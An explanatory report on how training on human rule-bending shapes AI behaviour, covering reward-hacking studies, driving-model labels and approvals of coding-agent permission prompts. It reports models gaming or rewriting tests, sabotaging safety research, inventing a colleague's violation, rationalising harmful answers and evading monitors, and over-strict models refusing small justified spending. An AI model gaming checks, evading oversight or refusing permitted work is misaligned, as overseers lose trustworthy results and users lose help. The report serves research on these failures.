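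Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the training with GPT-4.1. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, had another model grade the answers, and ran the training three times. The model trained on gamed answers gave some malicious or otherwise misaligned answers, while the model trained on honest answers did not. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first described it in models that were trained to write insecure code and then expressed hostility to humanity.

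It is uncertain whether lenient approvals would have a similar effect. Most of the examples in School of Reward Hacks are deliberate cheating, whereas most rows in an expense database are routine dinner approvals. Tan and colleagues also got misaligned answers after training GPT-4.1 only on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats unusual answers as malicious and becomes more malicious in general. If so, the effect depends on how strange the training examples look, and an approval for a $58 dinner doesn't look strange.

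### One cheat in eighty

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a training set containing rare examples of cheating that nobody had added on purpose. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. Instead of solving the puzzle, it can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

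The researchers collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. A company makes the same mistake of selecting only by outcome when it trains a model on every claim marked "approved", because some of those approvals may have broken the rules.

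Next, they fine-tuned smaller models on these attempts and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models whenever the test passed. Without the fine-tuning, only two of the eight models learned to cheat. After fine-tuning, several others did too, and two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, despite being fine-tuned on the same examples.

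The fine-tuning alone had left cheating close to zero. The rewards then increased it, because cheating earned full marks and was easier than solving the puzzle. For the expense office, this suggests that a few lenient approvals in the training data may do little harm until the developers start rewarding the model whenever a reviewer accepts its recommendation. The comparison is loose because reviewers reject some unwarranted claims, while the test accepted every successful cheat.

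A larger share of cheating examples generally made models cheat more. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time after training on the 5% set and about half the time after training on the others. Llama 3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, though it took longer with the 5% set.

The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see a few of the tests. Some wrote programs that returned the expected answers to those tests without solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. The puzzles had taught it to cheat differently, by rewriting tests, so it seems to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests. These figures are approximate because another model identified the cheating,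 and its judgments had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

### From cheating to sabotage

Two larger experiments found that models rewarded for cheating on programming tests went on to do worse things. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained this way in the company's own coding environments also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

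Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to get past the tests, and rewarded it for passing. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time. They then tested its conduct in other scenarios. In one, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, which gives it an incentive to invent a violation. On a combined misconduct score from 0 to 1, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

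Other attempts have produced weaker results. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic work with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that their models learned to cheat consistently, but that broader misconduct appeared only in some models and some training runs. Its own experiment found no broader misconduct, but the model rarely managed to cheat, so the experiment was a weak test of what successful cheating leads to.

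None of these experiments used approvals by a sympathetic or tired official. They make it plausible that the effects of training on small violations can spread to other behavior, but the more immediate risk in an expense office is that the model learns to approve other requests that people find awkward to refuse.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Developers who know that their training data contain a flaw can try inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the flaw to each training prompt, leave the recorded answers unchanged, and fine-tune the model as usual. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. The model should then show the flaw less often than if it had trained on the original prompts.

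Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They think this works because the instruction makes the recorded answer less surprising. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the recorded answer to a yes-or-no question. Each training step pushes up the model's score for that answer in proportion to

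1 − *p*

Suppose an untrained model would approve a $58 dinner 10% of the time. The push towards approving is then 0.9. If an instruction to approve small overruns raises the approval rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.1. The model then learns less from the example, so less carries over when the instruction is removed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flaw. One experiment shows that a model can learn to approve too much even when every approval in its training data is deserved. They trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a maths problem, and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. The user was always right, but the model still learned to agree with users who were wrong.

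Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this, and most of the instructions that worked lowered maths accuracy only slightly. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the flaw most strongly. In four of their five tests, how strongly an instruction brought out the flaw correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The approach failed in the fifth, where none of the written instructions brought out the flaw. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with harmful behaviour, which may arise because the model refuses to follow the instruction.

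In another of their experiments, every training example was a program that cheated on its test. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems properly after training than before. It had probably learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

Inoculation can also stop a violation from spreading to other behavior without stopping the violation. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on School of Reward Hacks with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions but still gamed tests, a behavior the instruction didn't cover. Jose and Stastny told their model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case. It learned to cheat but had about the same misconduct score as models that had never learned to. An expense company that wants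 a less lenient model would therefore have to name the leniency in its instruction.

Later tests are less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues found that an instruction inviting the model to cheat was associated with the highest average rate of misconduct. In comments on the post, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed instruction during training. Anthropic nevertheless used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports.

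When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on the number puzzles, it nearly eliminated cheating, but the model also solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Deleting the cheats from the fine-tuning data worked better. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. Reducing the reward for cheating also preserved honest performance.

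Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more likely to show the flaw when someone asked for it. One of these also became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

The method would be awkward to use on the expense record. If every approval above $50 carried an instruction to ignore the limit, the approval of the stranded technician's dinner would carry it too, and the model might unlearn the exception along with the leniency. Developers can attach the instruction to only some of the examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with an instruction to answer in Spanish attached only to the Spanish half, and the model later answered in French. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version that gives clean examples neutral or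 opposite instructions.

But developers can separate the examples only if they know which approvals were unwarranted, and then they could correct the labels instead, which is probably the better remedy. A narrower instruction, such as "approve small overruns to avoid an argument", might spare the technician without any sorting, but developers can't tell from the receipts which approvals it describes.

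### Training from a written specification

Developers can also train a model on a written policy instead of past approvals. OpenAI introduced an influential version of this, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the method starts with requests sorted into safety categories. Developers give a model the policy relevant to each request, and the model reasons about the request and answers it. They then fine-tune a model on the reasoning and answers without showing it the policy, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. After that, they train it further with reinforcement learning.

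The written policy can include a purpose as well as rules. *STAR-1* (2025), a publicly described version of this approach, uses eight policies that each state an objective and how the model should handle requests.

Khursheed and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in a similar way. They wrote a short constitution with five rules, including being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. First they trained the model on invented documents describing the rules. Then they had it answer questions with the constitution in view, discarded answers or reasoning that did not follow the constitution, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without showing it the constitution. Finally they used reinforcement learning, in which another model checked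 each answer against the constitution.

Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It gamed School of Reward Hacks tasks less often than before but cheated about as often on a set of realistic programming tasks. Its rate of lying fell during training, then returned almost to its starting level. Scores for scientific knowledge and following instructions dropped after the first stage and largely recovered by the end.

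For the expense office, this method would remove the reviewer's sympathy and haste from the training data. It could also make the model too strict. A model that can see the policy writes the training answers, and the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested in that position refused to spend an extra cent on flour. Training on a policy that contained only the $50 limit would probably teach the same rigidity. The finance director would have to write down what the limit is for and when to exceed it, then check that the training answers include dinners like the technician's.

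Refusing too much is a known side effect of safety training. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) mentions one attempt to reduce it by mixing refusals with maths problems. Checking answers against written criteria does not guarantee good answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that limitations in the criteria could lead even a strong checker to favour answers that judges without the criteria considered worse overall.

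### When later rewards contradict the rules

A model that has learned a written rule can lose it if later training rewards breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward their models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, the share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% by then and about matched the original model after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but they still reached 65%.

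The rule against harm does not seem to have caused even the delay. A model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted for about as long. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution also made little difference.

The constitution did change how the models justified their answers. The constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model.

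An expense model trained on the policy and then rewarded whenever a reviewer accepted its recommendation might similarly learn to justify each unwarranted dinner as an exception. A manager might find these explanations more convincing than a bare "approved".

Before rewarding their model for cheating, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and so appeared to have absorbed the principle. They had hoped this would prevent broader misconduct, as the inoculation instruction had, but the misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. Asking a model about a policy is therefore a poor test of what it will do after further training.

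Khursheed and colleagues also showed their models the constitution again after the harmful training, but refusals stayed far below their earlier level. A company that trains a model on its expense policy would need to test it again after any later training on reviewers' clicks, using expense claims that the finance director has already decided.

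## Driving systems and data that copy human violations

Driving is one of the few activities in which researchers can compare the written rule with what people do and what a model does. Test cars film the road and log their own speed and position many times a second, and software can check their movements against a map and the state of the traffic lights. These logs are more accurate than the Florida speeding tickets. They record the driver's decision as the path the car took. They do not include the driver's reason, although the cameras sometimes show one, such as a truck parked in the lane.

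### A programmed rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla sent some customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. It had a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop without coming to a halt.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a car to roll through a stop sign. The driver had to have turned the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a clear enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

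Tesla designed this exception and set its limits; the car did not learn it from human drivers. The limits seem intended to describe junctions where a full stop serves no purpose because there is nobody to give way to. But legislators had not made this exception, and it relied on the car's own detection, so if the cameras missed a cyclist, the condition that the car detected no cyclists would still have been met.

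Tesla met twice in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, to discuss the function. It then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but accepted that entering a junction without stopping may raise the risk of a collision. Tesla did not have to retrain anything, because the exception was a separate piece of software with known conditions.

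### Learning from graded clips

Tesla later changed how the software chooses a path. Walter Isaacson describes the change in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, in a passage quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun. Engineers had previously written hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply rules such as stopping at red lights and not crossing double yellow lines. The new planner was a neural network trained by imitation learning on video of human driving. By early 2023 it had analysed 10 million frames from customers' cars.

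Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded clips of Tesla customers' driving, and the company trained the network on those in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Balagopalan and colleagues showed that the question annotators are asked affects the labels they give, and passengers rating a ride were asked about neither the facts nor the law. A passenger who gives five stars probably wants a safe, smooth ride and may not mind a slow roll through an empty junction. Selecting drivers by these ratings can remove reckless ones from the data but keep any informal norms that good drivers share.

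Rolling through stop signs seems to be a norm among drivers. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which used a learned planner. Kothari's (2023) *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car with Musk, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk had first put the figure at barely 5%, and describes the corrected figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs.

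Saying that only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at every stop sign is very different from saying that drivers stop fully only 0.5% of the time. Suppose each driver passes ten stop signs and has a 59% chance of stopping fully at each one. Only about 0.5% of drivers would stop fully at all ten, although most individual stops would be complete. A model that copied the most common behaviour would then make full stops, but it would never do so if people stopped fully only once in 200 times.

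Musk said on the livestream that Tesla had trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it. Regulators may not have settled the question, though. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, a preview of Isaacson's book, reports that a federal safety agency, apparently NHTSA, was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits such as creeping at stop signs. The training had not fully worked by the livestream. At one stop sign the car slowed but did not stop, and it drove over the painted line. Musk also had to intervene when it nearly ran a red light.

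Removing a learned habit takes more work than disabling the 2020 function. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. Engineers cannot remove the habit by deleting code, so they have to change the examples or the training. If drivers fully stop one time in 200, a million clips of stop signs would contain about 5,000 correct examples, and labellers would have to find them.

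A habit may also be more dangerous in the model than in the driver. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Zimmerlin and colleagues, who trained driving models on demonstrations by an automated expert in a simulator. When Zimmerlin's team adjusted how the expert braked for pedestrians, the trained models hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change. Similarly, a person who rolls through a stop sign may have looked both ways first, and a model could learn to roll through without looking.

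Imitation can also teach a car necessary exceptions to traffic rules, such as crossing a lane line to get round an obstacle rather than waiting for someone to move it. Teslarati describes a demonstration in which Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the planner, showed Musk how the car handled rubbish bins, debris and upturned traffic cones. The learned planner could get round them even when that meant breaking some rules.

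### The federal investigation

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The complaints and reports mostly described cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

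In six of the crash reports, a car drove through a red light and hit other vehicles. In at least some of these incidents, the car had apparently come to a complete stop first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

None of this shows that the cars learned from people to break the law. Drivers often roll through stop signs, but they rarely wait at a red light and then drive through it, so imitation is a weaker explanation for these incidents. The cluster of incidents at one junction also suggests that the software mishandled something about its lights or layout.

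Tesla's answers to the agency could help settle this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter, asks for a timeline of each incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified the signals and signs, whether the classification was correct, and what the car planned to do. These details would distinguish a car that mistook red for green from one that recognised the red light and went anyway.

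The agency is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in. The software requires a fully attentive driver, who remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law. By the time of the letter, the agency had received 62 complaints, up from 44 in October.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek described it as one of three concurrent federal inquiries into the software. That month, NHTSA upgraded a different one to an engineering analysis, the next stage. According to NHTSA's notice, that inquiry concerns how well the software performs in reduced visibility, so the upgrade is not a finding about traffic violations.

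A newer complaint concerns speeding, which is also common among human drivers. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit near schools. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing the petition, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to grant it. The petition reports no crashes and does not establish whether the cars copied human speeds, misread the signs or did something else.

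### How NAVSIM forgives violations

Tesla's clips are private, but anyone can inspect the data behind NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving models. A model receives camera images from a real drive, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simulator carries out the plan, and the benchmark scores the result.

The current version of the score combines nine checks:

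*C* × *A* × *D* × *L* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K* + 2*H* + 2*E*) / 16

The first four are penalties for causing a collision (*C*), leaving the drivable area (*A*), driving against traffic (*D*) and running a red light (*L*). A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The rest form a weighted average of progress (*P*), keeping a safe time gap (*T*), lane keeping (*K*), smoothness (*H*) and consistency between successive plans (*E*).

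Suppose a truck is blocking the lane and the road is otherwise clear. A model that waits behind the truck for the full four seconds might score zero for progress and full marks for everything else, which gives 11/16, or 69%. A model that uses the opposite lane to drive round the truck could get zero for *D*, and therefore zero overall. It would then rank below the model that waited.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a forgiveness rule to prevent this. If the human driver failed a check in the same scene, the benchmark ignores the model's failure on that check. The human driver presumably went round the truck, so the model can do so without a penalty. The rule also protects models from mistakes in the data, such as a light that the map wrongly lists as red.

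This is less harmful than scoring a model by its agreement rate, because a model that stays in its lane can still get a full score when the human driver left the lane.

But the rule treats every human violation as a warranted exception. The model is excused whether the human driver left the lane to pass a truck or drifted out of it while looking at a phone. The size of the violation doesn't matter either. If the human driver fails the lane-keeping check by a few centimetres, the model can stray by several metres without losing any lane-keeping marks.

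Cao and colleagues warned that the rule could hide important failures. They tested the overall score by comparing the results of 83 planning programs with their results in a fully interactive simulator. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.89. However, the researchers left lane keeping, traffic lights and plan consistency out of the comparison because the simulator did not support them. The test therefore provides no evidence about lane-keeping forgiveness, the most common kind of forgiveness.

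Researchers still use the rule. *DriveWLA* (2026), an October paper on a new driving model, reports scores calculated with it. The benchmark has a second stage, in which models respond to computer-generated views of places where the car might have ended up. *WA-JEPA* (2026) notes that forgiveness does not apply in this stage.

### Sixteen thousand passes

Forgiving one planned path affects one score. In their September 2026 audit, Guo and colleagues examined what happened when developers used the same rule to produce training labels.

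The labels were for GTRS-Dense, a model that chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 candidate paths by predicting how each would do on each check. A program created the training data by simulating every candidate in every scene and recording the results. If the human driver had failed a check in a scene, the program then marked all the candidates as passing that check.

The auditors recovered the original results by rerunning the program with forgiveness switched off, then compared the two sets of labels across all 103,288 training scenes. The forgiveness rule had changed labels in 12,576 scenes. In 1,339 of these, every candidate had failed the forgiven check, so nothing useful was lost. In the other 11,237, or 10.9% of all scenes, the labels no longer separated candidates that passed a check from those that failed it.

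Lane keeping accounted for most of the loss. A path fails this check if it stays more than half a metre from the middle of the route for two seconds, not counting junctions. The rule made good and bad lane keeping score the same in 9,831 scenes. In a typical scene where the rule waived the lane-keeping check, about 14,400 of the 16,384 candidate paths had failed before the program marked them all as passing.

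Many of the human drivers had done little wrong. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane can be 0.8 metres off centre without touching a line, so a driver can fail the check without breaking any traffic law. In about a third of the 9,831 scenes, the driver never got more than a metre from the middle of the route. In 9%, the driver went more than 3.5 metres away, perhaps to overtake an obstacle, although distance alone does not show why.

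The forgiven candidates strayed much farther from the middle of the route than the human drivers did. Half of them got at least 6.1 metres away, while the median for the human drivers was 1.4 metres. Only 9% of the candidates stayed within half a metre of the human driver's path throughout, so very few were following the human driver round an obstacle.

Other labels still counted against many of them. About two-thirds had also left the drivable area, and the rule never waived that check in the training scenes. The rule changed only 1.4% of the labels used in training, but the damage was concentrated in scenes where human drivers strayed, which may be where a model most needs to learn the limits.

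The rule also waived 2,156 traffic-light failures. In about half of the scenes with these failures, every candidate had failed, which suggests that the fault often lay in the scene or its labels rather than in the driver's behaviour. In ten scenes, the rule marked every candidate as collision-free because the human driver's simulated path had failed the collision check.

NAVSIM's designers said they tried to remove poor human driving from the data by screening out scenes in which the driver scored below 0.8 on an earlier version of the benchmark. That version did not check lane keeping or traffic lights, so scenes in which the driver erred only in those ways passed the screening. As with Tesla's five-star drivers, selecting good examples removes only the faults that the selectors look for.

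### Measuring what the model learned

The auditors used AUC to find out whether the missing distinctions affected the trained model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher lane-keeping score to a randomly chosen candidate that keeps its lane than to a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that guesses gets 0.5.

The auditors tested GTRS-Dense on scenes it had not seen in training, using the original results as ground truth. The median AUC was 0.71 in scenes where the human driver had failed the lane-keeping check and 0.98 in scenes where the driver had passed. The auditors had matched the two groups by number of failing candidate paths, so that number does not explain the difference. Hydra-MDP, a second model whose settings used the same label file, scored 0.66 and 0.98.

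Scenes in which people leave their lane may be harder to judge, so the auditors compared the model's lane-keeping predictions with its predictions about leaving the drivable area, whose labels the rule had not changed. The model did much worse at predicting lane keeping in the forgiven scenes than their general difficulty would explain.

Most of the ability the model retained in the forgiven training scenes may not have been knowledge of lane keeping. Its lane-keeping predictions there had an AUC of 0.65. When the auditors ranked the same candidates by its drivable-area predictions instead, the AUC was 0.62. A path that leaves the road has usually left its lane too, so a model can reject the worst candidates without having learned where the lane is.

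### Training with the original labels

Comparing scenes cannot fully separate the effect of the labels from the difficulty of the scenes, so Guo and colleagues also varied the labels directly. They trained the released version of GTRS-Dense for 300 more steps with one of three sets of labels. The first set kept the forgiven passes, the second restored the original results, and the third withheld the label wherever the rule had applied. They trained three models on each set.

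The table shows the range of changes across the three models, in points out of 100, compared with models that kept the forgiven passes. The auditors scored all the plans with forgiveness switched off. "Forgiven scenes" are test scenes in which the human driver failed at least one of five checks, but the AUC column covers only lane-keeping failures.

| Labels for forgiven checks | AUC, forgiven scenes | Lane keeping, forgiven scenes | Plan consistency, forgiven scenes | Overall score, all scenes |
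|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as passes | 0.71 to 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Original results restored | 0.82 to 0.84 | +2.5 to +3.5 | −7.6 to −6.3 | −0.2 to +0.1 |
| Withheld | 0.72 to 0.73 | +0.6 to +0.8 | −1.8 to −0.1 | 0.0 to +0.2 |

Restoring the original results improved lane keeping much more in the forgiven scenes than elsewhere, where the gain was 0.3 to 0.7 points. This is good evidence that the forgiven labels had made the model worse at keeping its lane. The AUC stayed well below 0.98, either because 300 steps were too few to undo the earlier training or because the forgiven scenes are harder.

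A driving model makes a new plan many times during a journey. Alongside the improvement, the restored labels made successive plans agree less often, which may give passengers a jerky ride. Agreement also declined in scenes where the lane-keeping result had not changed, so the decline was not just a side effect of steering back into the lane.

The overall score did not distinguish the models with restored labels from those with forgiven labels. Lane keeping and plan consistency have the same weight in the formula, so a loss on one can cancel a gain on the other. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the labels made no difference, even though the cars drove differently.

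Switching on the benchmark's own forgiveness hid even more of the change. The gain in lane keeping on the forgiven scenes shrank to between 0.1 and 0.5 points, because the benchmark no longer counted most of the failures that the new labels had fixed. A team that chose its training labels by the official score would have little reason to restore the original results.

The restored labels also moved the planned paths an average of 5 to 8 centimetres further from the human driver's path in the forgiven scenes. The models with better lane keeping would therefore have scored slightly worse on a measure that rewarded closeness to the human driver.

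All these results come from one model that had already been trained on the forgiven labels. The main differences persisted when the auditors extended training to 530 steps. A model trained from the start on the original results might behave differently.

### Withholding a label

The original results can also be the wrong labels. If a truck blocks the lane, a sensible path round it counts as a failure, and a model trained on these results may learn to wait. When the auditors combined the checks with a version of the formula that the model uses to choose a path, the original results ruled out all 16,384 candidates in 1,589 training scenes, so they could not show which was best.

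Developers can avoid this by recording no label when the human driver fails a check. A pass trains the model to treat every candidate path as keeping its lane, and a fail penalises the sensible path round the truck. Without that label, the model can still learn from the other checks in the scene, such as whether a path hits anything. Some automatic data-labelling tools already let a rule abstain in this way.

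In the audit, withholding labels had smaller harms and smaller benefits than restoring them. Plan consistency did not clearly fall. Lane keeping rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 points across all scenes, but the gain on the forgiven scenes was not distinguishable from chance, and by 530 steps the overall gain was no longer clear.

That is a hard test for the method, because the model had already trained on the forgiven passes for 4,800 steps, and withholding a label does not correct what it had learned. A fairer test would withhold the labels from the start.

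The program could also forgive less, excusing a candidate only if it stays close to the human driver's path. A candidate that followed the driver round the truck would pass, but one that swerved six metres off course would fail. When the auditors repeated the lane-keeping check, measuring from the human driver's path instead of the middle of the route, 64% of the forgiven candidates still failed. Such a rule would keep many of the distinctions that the current one erases, but it would still excuse a model for copying a driver who had merely drifted.

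For those cases, developers could ask people to watch camera footage from a sample of the forgiven scenes and say why the driver left the middle of the lane. If the footage shows a truck or a fallen branch, developers could forgive the paths that go around it. They could restore the failure if the road is empty, and leave the label out if the reviewers can't tell.

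## What people approve when they supervise AI agents

Driving logs show what a person did but not why, whereas people who supervise AI agents at least answer an explicit question. A coding agent uses a language model to write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Before it does something that could cause harm, it usually shows a permission prompt asking the user to allow or refuse the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. A busy user can answer hundreds of them, and developers could use the answers to train a model to respond in the user's place.

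In the expense office, the finance director wrote the rule and a reviewer applied it. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer does both jobs, because the agent is supposed to do what that person wants. That person can still approve a command by mistake, for example by allowing it without reading it and not realizing that it deletes a week's work. So an approval is good training data only if the user would still give it after understanding the action. At work, the employer's security policy also applies.

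### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). As with the over-limit claims, the approval rate alone does not show how many approvals were deserved. Most commands are probably routine, so a user who read every prompt carefully might also approve nearly all of them.

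Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but users are also judging different things. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind, whereas a command is usually one small step in work the user has already requested. A model may therefore learn a lot from rejected plans about what users want built, but less about which commands are dangerous.

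Many users have stopped answering permission prompts one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A log that marks all these commands as permitted therefore includes many that nobody considered individually.

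*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a decision. For instance, some prompts show only the name of a script, not which files it will change.

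### A planted command

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

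Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If a developer had used the testers' decisions as training data, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labeled "approved". A model that gave the most likely answer would then have approved all 1,053.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Lipsky's account of how workload makes officials lenient, although testers who had long sessions may have been less careful to begin with. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A developer who kept only the early decisions from each session would have slightly better data, but most of the labels on dangerous commands would still be wrong.

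The testers also caught very little that the automated check missed, refusing only six of the 116 commands it let through. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

These testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing there was worth protecting, and might have checked more carefully if their own files had been at risk. On the other hand, a developer with a deadline might check less carefully than a tester who knows somebody is watching. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it cited the results when it made the automated check the default for most individual and team users. The experiment shows that people can approve a long series of prompts while paying almost no attention to them, but it is weaker evidence of how often developers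 miss a dangerous command in their own work.

### What developers say about their approvals

Developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

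Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, and that a tool should not treat them alone as proof that the user wants the same decision in future. Many of these approvals would be what this report calls convenient rule-bending, except that the person who saves effort by approving often also bears the risk.

Some approvals probably deserve more trust than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A developer could give more weight to decisions on these requests. But these figures are self-reported, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a command that should have stood out.

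Refusals are ambiguous too. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may object to that one action, or to any solution that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean. Without that information, a model trained on the refusal could learn a rule that is too narrow or too broad.

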